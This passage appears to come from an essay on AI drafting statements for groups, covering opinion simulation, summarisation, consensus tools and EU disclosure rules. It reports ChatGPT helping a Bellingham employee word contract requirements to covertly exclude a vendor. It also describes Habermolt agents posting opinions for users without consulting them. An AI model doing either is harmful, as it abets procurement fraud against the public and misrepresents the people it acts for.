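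Hidden authorship was routine long before AI, and few people would object if an aide had secretly written Franklin's letter to Larsen. AI makes more difference in replies like the one Garcia received, because an aide who writes a sympathetic answer has to think about the complaint for at least a few minutes. Politicians can also be open about using AI. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* that San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, openly says his aides ask ChatGPT to help with talking points.

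A human drafter can also refuse. In 2025 a Bellingham city employee helping to choose new billing software asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one company, VertexOne. The employee then asked it to adjust one requirement to exclude a rival "without explicitly saying so". KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* reports that ChatGPT complied without questioning the request, and that some of its wording went into the city's official documents unchanged. VertexOne won the contract with a bid about a million dollars higher than its rival's. It is unclear how much the wording affected the result. The city opened an independent investigation.

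Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that biased requirements are equally wrong with or without AI, and that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower. A colleague asked to write such requirements might have objected or reported the request, and one whom Spell asked to make an email sound lawful might have suggested calling the city attorney first. ChatGPT did not object in Bellingham, but the exchange left a written record of exactly what the employee had asked for, which a spoken request would not have done.

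## Can a language model tell what a group thinks?

When ChatGPT misread the 29 comments in Everett, an employee could compare its summary with what residents had written. The hypothetical union secretary gave the assistant no comments from members, so it was guessing when it wrote "our members are angry." Researchers have tested language models both on guessing a group's views from its name and on reporting views from material the group supplied, and the guesses are much less trustworthy.

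### Writing as a union

Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal and let anybody comment on it. The comments show what unions, companies, campaigners and individuals each argued about the same proposal. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of these comments from 44 agencies, and uses 558 sets of proposals and comments to test whether language models could predict what people would say.

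Five models, the newest being GPT-5, read the provisions of each proposal and listed the claims commenters were likely to make. A claim might be that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers. For each prediction, the researchers found the closest real claims about the same proposal, and another model judged whether they made the same point. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the predicted claims matched a real one. The models were much better at imitating how commenters write and argue, with 65 to 82 per cent of the argument types and stylistic features in their comments also appearing in real ones.

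About 5 per cent of the claims GPT-5-mini generated opposed a provision outright, compared with 30 per cent of people's claims. About 60 per cent of its arguments were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and hardly any drew on experience.

The researchers then had the models write as each of seven kinds of commenter, including a labour union, a company and an individual citizen. When a model's claim matched a real one, they checked which group had made the real claim. For each persona, they divided the share of matches that came from a given group by the share expected by chance. If unions made 10 per cent of the real claims, for example, chance would give them 10 per cent of the matches, and a ratio of 1.15 would mean 11.5 per cent. The ratios were 1.04 to 1.15 for the group the model was writing as and 1.03 to 1.07 for the other groups. Having a model write as a union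 therefore made it hardly any more likely to raise the points that unions had raised.

Personas changed which side the models took. On points that both GPT-5 and a union had raised, GPT-5 agreed with the union 76 per cent of the time when writing as a government agency and 51 per cent when writing as an individual. Personas also helped the models cover more of what people had said. GPT-5's coverage rose from 38 to 60 per cent, but mostly because it wrote about three times as many claims.

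These ratios do not prove that a model can't write well for a union. The union persona was a short description of unions in general rather than a particular one, and Spangher and colleagues tested only one prompt for each persona. Mistakes by the judging model would tend to push the ratios towards 1, which could hide a small effect. Commenters are a self-selected group, so a claim that nobody submitted might still be popular among a union's members. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model.

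Most of the models agreed with unions less than with any other group, and so did other commenters. When Spangher and colleagues put real comments from other proposals through the same process, those comments agreed with 14 per cent of the unions' claims and with 23 to 36 per cent of other groups' claims. The models seem to have reflected the typical commenter's views rather than a particular bias against unions. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with only 6 per cent of the models' claims, so a letter that a model drafts for a union could easily miss what its members care about most.

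Giving GPT-5 more information helped more than giving it a persona. Three relevant facts from comments on other proposals raised the share of its claims that matched a real claim from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. The union secretary could have given it better information in a few lines.

### Members as stereotypes

Organisations wrote many of the comments in *DOCKET*, so they are an imperfect guide to what ordinary members think. Surveys record people's own answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. For comparison, they built a simple table of the most common answers among people with similar details. On American social attitudes, the best model was only as accurate as the table. On values across 63 countries, the models were 14 to 22 percentage points less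 accurate than the table when they had to give a single answer.

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly people's answers depended on the group they belonged to. They used a statistic called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

The share of variation in people's answers explained by their group is 0 per cent if knowing the group doesn't help you predict someone's answer, and 100 per cent if it lets you predict the answer exactly. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped people at least as strongly as the smallest one did.

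Researchers often call this problem flattening. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that models given a demographic identity reduce a varied group to a single stereotype. This fits Chen and colleagues' result, because if a model gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer, group membership appears to explain almost all the variation in answers.

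*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) seems to report the opposite. Replacing a person's entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not reliably towards what the new group thought. Attributes based on race worked worst. The two studies used different surveys and methods, so both results could be right. Neither gives a drafter a reason to trust a model's answer just because the prompt named the right group.

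Models do better with whole populations. When Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single prediction, the models came close to the overall spread of American opinion. That could help someone estimate how Americans divide on a question, but the members of one union branch are not a random sample of Americans. Models also do better with detailed information about the people. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, models given a two-hour interview with each participant reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did two weeks later.

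### Deciding what is good for people

A drafter could stop guessing what members want and write what would be best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* compares these approaches, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o invented 100 Americans, each with a biography, and the models voted on policies on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", giving a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the six scores into a total for each option:

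U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The option with the higher total got the vote. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

On contested policies, trustees that gave more weight to the long term moved towards the model's default answer, the one it gave without any biography. GPT-4o's votes matched its default answer 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57 and 72 per cent. The shift was largest for people who disagreed with the models. Averaged across the models, agreement rose from 19 to 62 per cent for the invented Republicans but fell from 92 to 86 per cent for the invented Democrats.

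*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) suggests one possible cause. It reports that training on human feedback can entrench certain viewpoints in a model, and that these viewpoints then persist no matter whom the model is simulating.

Trustees had an advantage where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent among delegates to nearly 100 per cent among trustees. But the voters were invented, so nobody can check whether either set of votes served them. The experiment also covered individuals rather than groups with their own procedures. Even so, the branch should be wary of an assistant that tries to judge its members' interests. There is no expert consensus on whether they should accept 3 per cent, so the assistant might well give them its own opinion.

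### When the group's voice disappears

An assistant can also change a group's voice when the group has supplied the content. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write short English texts on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like Americans and describe their own food and festivals from an outsider's point of view.

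Indigenous peoples may face a worse version of this problem, although direct evidence about their official statements is scarce. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators representing 71 regions of India examined stories that six models had written about Indian cultures. Misrepresentations were common, and worse for lesser-known regions and in Indian languages. Yet the models answered factual questions about those cultures with surprisingly high accuracy. A model that correctly answers a tribal council's questions about its people may therefore still misrepresent them in a draft. Many Indigenous peoples have far less written about them than India's better-known regions, which probably makes mistakes more likely.

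Mentioning an identity can also change what a model writes. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), seven of eight models moved towards the "pro" side of an argument when the user's biography identified them as Indigenous, while the eighth, Claude Haiku 5.5, moved the other way. A requester's background could therefore affect a draft for a tribal council, even though it isn't evidence of what the council decided.

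Editing by a language model can change what a text says. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, along with a human expert's feedback. The models changed the essays' meaning significantly even when told only to fix the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The model removed "perhaps" and said America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Students revising their own essays made smaller changes, in more varied directions.

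In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users were more likely to say the writing was not in their voice. People chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. But a neutral letter would be a serious failure for a committee that had voted to reject an offer.

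*Voice Under Revision* (2026) also describes evidence that even minimal AI edits make prose more formal and impersonal, with much less first-person expression. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that AI rewriting of research abstracts weakens the traces of a writer's native language, although the study had AI rewrite every abstract in full, which few real authors would do. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews similar findings, including one that college essays written by models disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants.

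Religious language is especially easy to distort because much of it looks ordinary. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared language models with fixed rules for finding religious language in texts by environmental and religious organisations. Both approaches had difficulty, and the models sometimes responded that more context was needed. An assistant editing a Quaker minute might replace "the sense of the meeting" with "the majority view", which reads smoothly but describes a different way of making decisions.

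### Summarising what people said

A model given members' actual opinions no longer has to guess them, but it may still leave some out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this by having 18 models summarise 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten public questions. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a smaller model on 3,600 people's judgements of how well a summary represented their own opinion, among other qualities.

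They then collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Software also picked out opinions that were unusual in content, such as a comment that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. When the researchers chose opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

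These gaps are modest, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

The pattern is more convincing because it appeared under both definitions of a minority, which picked out largely different people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that people who feel outnumbered often write hesitantly, which makes their views easy to overlook, and that models pass over unusual arguments in favour of common ones. A union member's rare but serious complaint could be overlooked for either reason.

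Another option is to choose real opinions and quote them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of doing this fairly. Under one common rule, justified representation, any large enough group that agrees on an opinion must have at least one member who approves of a selected opinion. If the organisers select seven opinions, a group is large enough when it contains at least a seventh of the participants. Two very popular opinions may satisfy this rule and leave the other five places unconstrained, so researchers have proposed stricter versions. Quoting members also preserves their wording, but someone still has to write the rest of the letter.

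### What a drafter may infer

A drafter can infer from the words "union branch" that there is probably a committee and that pay and safety are likely concerns, which is enough to suggest questions to ask the secretary. In *DOCKET*, GPT-5 commented on 95 per cent of the provisions that people had commented on, largely because it commented on nearly every provision. A model could therefore draw up a useful list of subjects for a committee to consider, as long as nobody mistakes the list for the committee's views.

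Past statements are better evidence because they show what the group has committed itself to and how it likes to put things. If the branch resolved last year to oppose any rise below inflation, and inflation is now 4 per cent, a drafter can write that an offer of 3 per cent falls short of branch policy, but not that the committee has rejected it. Old letters are poor evidence of members' feelings, since a previous drafter may have invented the anger in them.

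Minutes are the best evidence of a decision, but they often include little about the reasons for it. Suppose the minutes record that the committee voted 5–4 to reject the offer, and that two members reported complaints about night shifts. The assistant could write that the committee had rejected the offer and heard complaints about night shifts, but it could not infer that the complaints were the reason for the vote or that the committee was united. The committee would have to decide whether to tell the employer that four members wanted to accept.

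## What happens to disagreement when AI writes one statement for many people?

Even a complete record of how everyone voted may not be enough to produce a statement. Suppose the invented union committee now meets, and all nine members agree to accept the employer's offer if it both keeps up with prices and protects jobs, and otherwise to reject it. They then split into three blocks of three.

| | Does it keep up with prices? | Does it protect jobs? | Accept the offer? |
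|---|---|---|---|
| Block one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block two | Yes | No | No |
| Block three | No | Yes | No |
| Whole committee | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 6–3 |

Every member has applied the rule correctly. But a draft that reported each majority view would say that the offer keeps up with prices and protects jobs, and that the committee rejects it. The employer could fairly reply that the committee's own rule requires it to accept the offer.

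Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma, and because of it, Pettit thinks a group's voice cannot simply follow the majority on each issue. He adds that later proofs found a similar risk in roughly any procedure that settles each issue from the members' views on that issue alone. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that the same problem can arise when a group averages numerical estimates or takes their median. Suppose three members estimate the cost of a better offer. One thinks it would cost £3,000 each for 100 staff, another £1,000 each for 200, and the third £2,000 each for 300. The median estimates are 200 staff, £2,000 each and a total of £300,000, but 200 times £2,000 is £400,000.

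### Any repair is a decision

To write a coherent letter, the committee has to drop at least one of its three majority views. It could accept the offer, against the wishes of six members. It could reject the offer for falling behind prices, although six members think it keeps up, or for threatening jobs, although six think it protects them. It could also say that the offer fails on both counts, which is consistent, but no member believes that.

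The choice affects what the union gets. An employer who reads that prices are the problem may offer a 4 per cent pay rise, while one who reads that jobs are the problem may promise no redundancies. An assistant that removed the contradiction would be choosing what the union bargains for, and its letter would seem more sensible than an accurate report of the votes.

Pettit's solution is a straw-vote procedure in which the members vote on each issue in turn and adopt the result provisionally. After each vote, they check whether the result is consistent with the earlier ones. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to give up. Here the conflict appears at the vote on the offer and involves all three votes.

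Pettit would also allow a subcommittee to do the checking, or to list the consistent packages and let the members choose between them. An assistant could do either job well, since both are matters of logic. Choosing a package is different because the votes don't determine the answer. If the members don't agree, Pettit says, they fail as a group and might have to dissolve, though a union committee would more likely adjourn.

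### The Habermas Machine

A group can look for wording that most of its members would endorse, instead of voting on fixed questions. Google DeepMind built a system to find such wording, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a joint text. The researchers tested it on small groups, usually of five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

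1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model trained for the task writes many candidate statements based on these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging from that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings using a form of ranked-choice voting in which near-identical candidates do not split the vote.
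5. The participants see several of the resulting statements and rank them. They then privately write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a group member who had received some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and had no chance to revise their statements after critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers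 controlled for length.

Asking for critiques helped, with between 64 and 68 per cent of participants' choices favouring the revised statement over the original. To test whether people simply preferred whatever they saw last, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some revisions took account of the critiques and others ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher. A committee could copy this step without special software by asking each member what is wrong with a draft before anyone votes on it.

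### How much weight did minorities get?

To measure this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated the group statement as a mixture of the two sides:

s = w × m + (1 − w) × M

Here s is the statement's position, m is the minority's, M is the majority's, and w is the weight the minority received. For example, if the minority is at 0 and the majority at 10, a statement at 7.1 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. On average, minorities made up 29 per cent of a group, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

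These figures suggest that the machine did not just side with the majority. But a statement can move towards the middle by becoming vaguer, without including any minority arguments. The measure is also rough, since the position of someone's text explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in the positions people reported. When 155 outside raters read the statements, they found the machine's better than the human mediators' at capturing the majority's perspective, but no different at including the minority's.

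Disagreement shrank within the groups as well as in the text. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When group members only read each other's opinions, their views did not move closer together. Where people disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so opinion drifted somewhat towards the majority. The researchers found no sign that this drift happened because participants saw more statements on the majority's side.

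In about two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their view best, and in the rest they preferred what they had written themselves. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't agree with all of it. Such an endorsement would be enough for a committee that wants to know whether its members will stand by a letter, but it would not justify writing "we all believe" in that letter.

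### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine always produces a statement, so the process cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. The participants write and vote alone, so they never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who treated openness to agreement as a condition for genuine discussion but did not expect every discussion to end in agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is.

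The complaint that the process cannot end in disagreement is serious for a union. If a branch's members are split over whether to strike, they need to know before they start a dispute, and a skilful compromise could hide the split. Palomo Hernández is less convincing in claiming that the system treats its result as final. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the original team, describes the system's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject. Palomo Hernández's charge that the system simply maximises total satisfaction fits a 2022 predecessor better, because the Habermas Machine combines rankings. The 2026 paper points out that adding up the strength of people's preferences could reward anyone who exaggerates.

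In the same discussion, common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A statement like this would answer much of Palomo Hernández's objection. However, the system selects statements by predicted rankings, so it would choose this one only if it predicted that participants would prefer it to a compromise that plays down the disagreement.

Tessler and colleagues also raise three possible problems. In very large groups, searching for maximum endorsement might produce short, bland statements. Participants could misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

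One proposal for large groups is to work in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. Each table would find common ground, and the system would then look for agreement among groups of tables. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. But if one person at each table held the same unusual view, all 100 tables might drop it, and the final statement would omit a view that 100 residents shared.

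### Agents for people who are not there

The Habermas Machine requires people to write, read and vote. Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents do this for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), written by the site's builders, covers 140 deliberations involving 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user has chosen and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, without consulting the user. It also ranks the statements that agents have proposed for the whole group, and may add one of its own. The site combines the rankings to pick a winner. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next checks, so the winner can change without any user doing anything.

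Users can instead ask their agent to join a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them about the topic. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions from each process were to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where 1 means the software treats two texts as identical in meaning. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written without a topic interview and 0.649 for those written after one. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical safety governance is".

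The obvious explanation is that agents fill the gaps in their notes with whatever a language model would normally say. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747). Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive either. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 that agents wrote unprompted, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate, since a group of users might really agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), a study of simulated discussions, gives some further reason to suspect that agents exaggerate agreement.

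Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one, even though the site emails users each week about an action that may misrepresent them. Correcting an agent's notes changes its future opinions but not those it has already submitted. The silence of the other 83 is weaker evidence of endorsement than the informed silence Ludwig had in mind, because many of them probably did not know what their agents had written.

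### Representative or useful?

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. They wanted statements that agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. Two language models judged the statements. For each agent, a judge compared a method's statement with a baseline that a single model wrote when asked for a position the majority would endorse. The judges also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

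| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict. A statement that stays close to shared views tends to be general, and adding a deadline or a responsible person gives people something to reject. The union's letter has the same problem. All nine members could sign "we have concerns about the offer", but that sentence would not help them negotiate.

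The evidence for the conflict is weaker than it sounds, because the AI judges disagreed sharply about the specific statements. GPT-5.4 mini predicted that agents would usually prefer the baseline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted that they would favor the specific statements over the baseline almost as often as they would favor those from Habermolt's own method. Nobody asked the users which statements they preferred. A committee would do better to show its members a vague draft and a specific one and see which they support.

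Low and colleagues suggest that a designer could have a model make the winning statement more specific. This might make it more useful to a policymaker, but the model would add any new details after the ranking. The strike deadline in the union secretary's original draft was this kind of detail, and the members should vote on it.

### Passing on an objection anonymously

People who disagree with a powerful majority may keep quiet, and then no drafting method can include their views. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways an AI could help. They put 96 people into 24 groups of four, each with three "senior" members in the majority and one "junior" member in the minority. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader.

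In one version, the AI joined the chat after every eight messages and questioned the emerging consensus. In the other, it still raised its own counterarguments, but the junior member could also send it private messages. The AI paraphrased these and posted them as its own opinions, so that the seniors could not tell whether anyone in the group disagreed.

The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. The private channel got junior members to participate more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had expected. Since the AI raised counterarguments in both versions, the channel itself probably caused these feelings. A junior member who used it had to watch the group discuss a reworded version of their objection, and could not claim it without giving up their anonymity.

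Participants in this experiment played assigned roles, so people with real jobs at stake might value anonymity more. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should not add a member's objection to a joint draft without being asked, because the member may want to choose the words or want colleagues to know who raised it.

### A fair set of statements

If one text can't represent everyone, a group could publish several. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, usually over a fixed list of options. A language model can write new options and predict who would like them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses these abilities to produce a set of k statements for n people, with a guarantee about whom the set represents.

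They call the guarantee balanced justified representation. It is a stricter form of the justified representation rule for selecting members' opinions, and requires the process to match each person to one statement, with about n/k people for each. The set then fails if there is a group S and some possible statement α for which all of the following hold, where uᵢ measures how well a statement captures person i's view and θ is any threshold:

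- S contains at least n/k people.
- Everyone in S would rate α at θ or higher, so uᵢ(α) ≥ θ.
- Everyone in S has been matched to a statement they rate below θ.

With nine committee members and three statements, n/k is three, so each three-member block in the pay dispute is just large enough for the guarantee to apply. One statement might say that the offer passes both tests, another that it threatens jobs, and another that it falls behind prices. If each block felt that one of these statements expressed its view exactly, a set that left all three members of a block with something worse would break the guarantee. The guarantee would not protect a view shared by only two members. As under the ordinary rule, one well-matched member of a block is enough to satisfy the guarantee for that block.

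Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They gathered the views of 100 Americans, produced five statements, and asked another 100 people how well their matched statement captured their opinion. Eighty-four said "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave an answer below "well".

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, which no model does. In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the model's errors grow. Their process looks for a statement that many people would rate highly. If the statement has enough supporters for its length, the process keeps it, sets those supporters aside and searches again for the remaining people. When no statement qualifies, the process lowers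 the standard.

They also limit the total length, so that a group's share of the words matches its share of the people. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, so giving both opinions equal space would mislead readers about how common each is. With a 100-word limit, the nine would get 90 words and the dissenter 10. This split represents the group's opinions fairly, but ten words may not be enough to explain an unfamiliar objection.

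For documents that must be a single text, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, use the proportional veto core, which gives each group a power to block that grows with its size. Roughly, three of the nine committee members could block a statement if they all preferred more than two thirds of the possible alternatives to it. Chooi and colleagues prove that their method will, with high probability, find a statement that approximately meets this standard. They tested it on artificial preferences, so we don't yet know whether real minorities would feel that such a statement respected them.

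### Leaving the disagreement in

Ordinary drafting can also preserve disagreement. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes that every AI draft include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any conflict the group has not resolved. Each phrase would link to the contributions behind it, members could challenge a phrase that misrepresented them, and the group would have to approve the final text. Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole, but a committee could adopt most of it with a shared document and a meeting.

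The simplest way to report disagreement is to give the vote. "The committee rejected the offer by six votes to three" is true and short, but it omits the six members' different reasons, and the employer learns from it that three members wanted to accept. A fuller version could add that three members rejected the offer over jobs and three over prices. The employer could then point out that most of the committee disagreed with each complaint, so the members may reasonably prefer to keep the details in their minutes.

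A minority can also write its own statement. Appeal courts have long allowed this. Judges who disagree with the result can publish a dissent, and those who agree with it for different reasons can write separately. According to Pettit, the discursive dilemma generalises a paradox that legal scholars found in judicial hearings. In the union, the three members who wanted to accept would have to write or approve their own paragraph. If the secretary voted to reject the offer and asked an assistant to add "the minority view", the assistant would be guessing at the reasons of three people it had not heard from.

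Often the best solution is to claim less. The nine members disagree about the offer, but they all accept the rule they used to judge it. Their letter could say that the committee has rejected this offer and will accept one that both keeps up with prices and protects jobs, then ask the employer for a commitment on each. Every member could honestly support this letter, and it gives the employer something definite to answer. It avoids the contradiction because it does not say which condition the offer failed to meet.

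Sometimes the committee cannot make even the narrower claim. If the members had not agreed on a rule, or if half of them would refuse to act on the result, a joint statement would commit the committee to something it could not carry out. The secretary could instead tell the employer that the committee has met but not yet reached a position, and individual members could write in their own names. It is easier to decide whether to issue a joint statement before anyone asks for a draft, because an AI assistant can turn nine conflicting opinions into a persuasive page within seconds.

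## Should readers be told that AI wrote the text?

An employer who receives the branch committee's letter might want to know whether AI helped to write it and whether the committee approved it. The employer could learn only the first from a line saying "Drafted with AI". In the original example, the assistant wrote nearly all of the letter and the committee had not met, so the line would have been true, but the employer would still have mistaken the letter for the committee's decision. The line would have been equally true if the committee had read the draft on Thursday, deleted the strike deadline and voted for the rest, although the letter would then have committed the committee. The secretary could also have written the letter without AI and sent it on Wednesday without the committee's approval.

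Lawmakers and public bodies have mostly written rules about the use of AI. Their exceptions for text that somebody has reviewed are more relevant to whether the group approved the text, but don't settle that question.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required "deployers" to disclose that AI generated or manipulated any text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" (European Commission, *Article 50*). Deployers are organisations and people who use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They don't have to make this disclosure if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

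The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not delay this duty or change its wording. It gave AI companies until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce, but only for systems on the market before 2 August. The extension does not apply to a council that uses one of those systems to write a notice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence and internal messages do not count, even when people write them for work. Under the guidelines, matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and economic developments that people might reasonably debate.

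The European Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling or giving cursory approval is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find out easily who that is and how to contact them.

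These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for complying. Organisations that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

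### When would a council's notice need a label?

Suppose a town council in an EU country uses an AI assistant to draft a notice explaining why it will close a swimming pool. If the council puts the notice on its website, it is publishing text that informs people about a public service. The deployer is the council, not the employee who typed the prompt. Whether the notice needs a label depends mostly on what happens between drafting and publication. The table applies the European Commission's guidelines to some likely cases.

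| What the council does | Label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who knows the subject checks the costs, dates and reasons, and the council takes public responsibility for the notice | No | It meets both conditions of the exception |
| An employee corrects the spelling and posts the notice | Yes | Nobody has reviewed the substance |
| An officer approves the notice, then has the assistant shorten it, which changes one of the reasons | Yes, unless someone reviews it again | AI changed the substance after the review |
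| Councillors pass the notice in a batch with other business, and nobody has checked it | Yes | The approval was cursory |
| The council emails the text to one resident who complained | No | Private correspondence is not published text |

The batch vote shows that a group can approve a text without reviewing it. The councillors' vote may make the notice the council's own under its rules, but EU law would still require a label because nobody examined the text. Conversely, a union branch secretary in the EU could check an AI-drafted press release carefully, take legal responsibility for it and publish it without a label, even if the committee had never seen it.

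A thorough review might still catch the false claims in such a press release. A reviewer could check "The branch committee has considered the offer" against the minutes, and "our members are angry" also needs some evidence. But reviewers may not think to check such familiar phrases, and are more likely to look up a figure such as the inflation rate.

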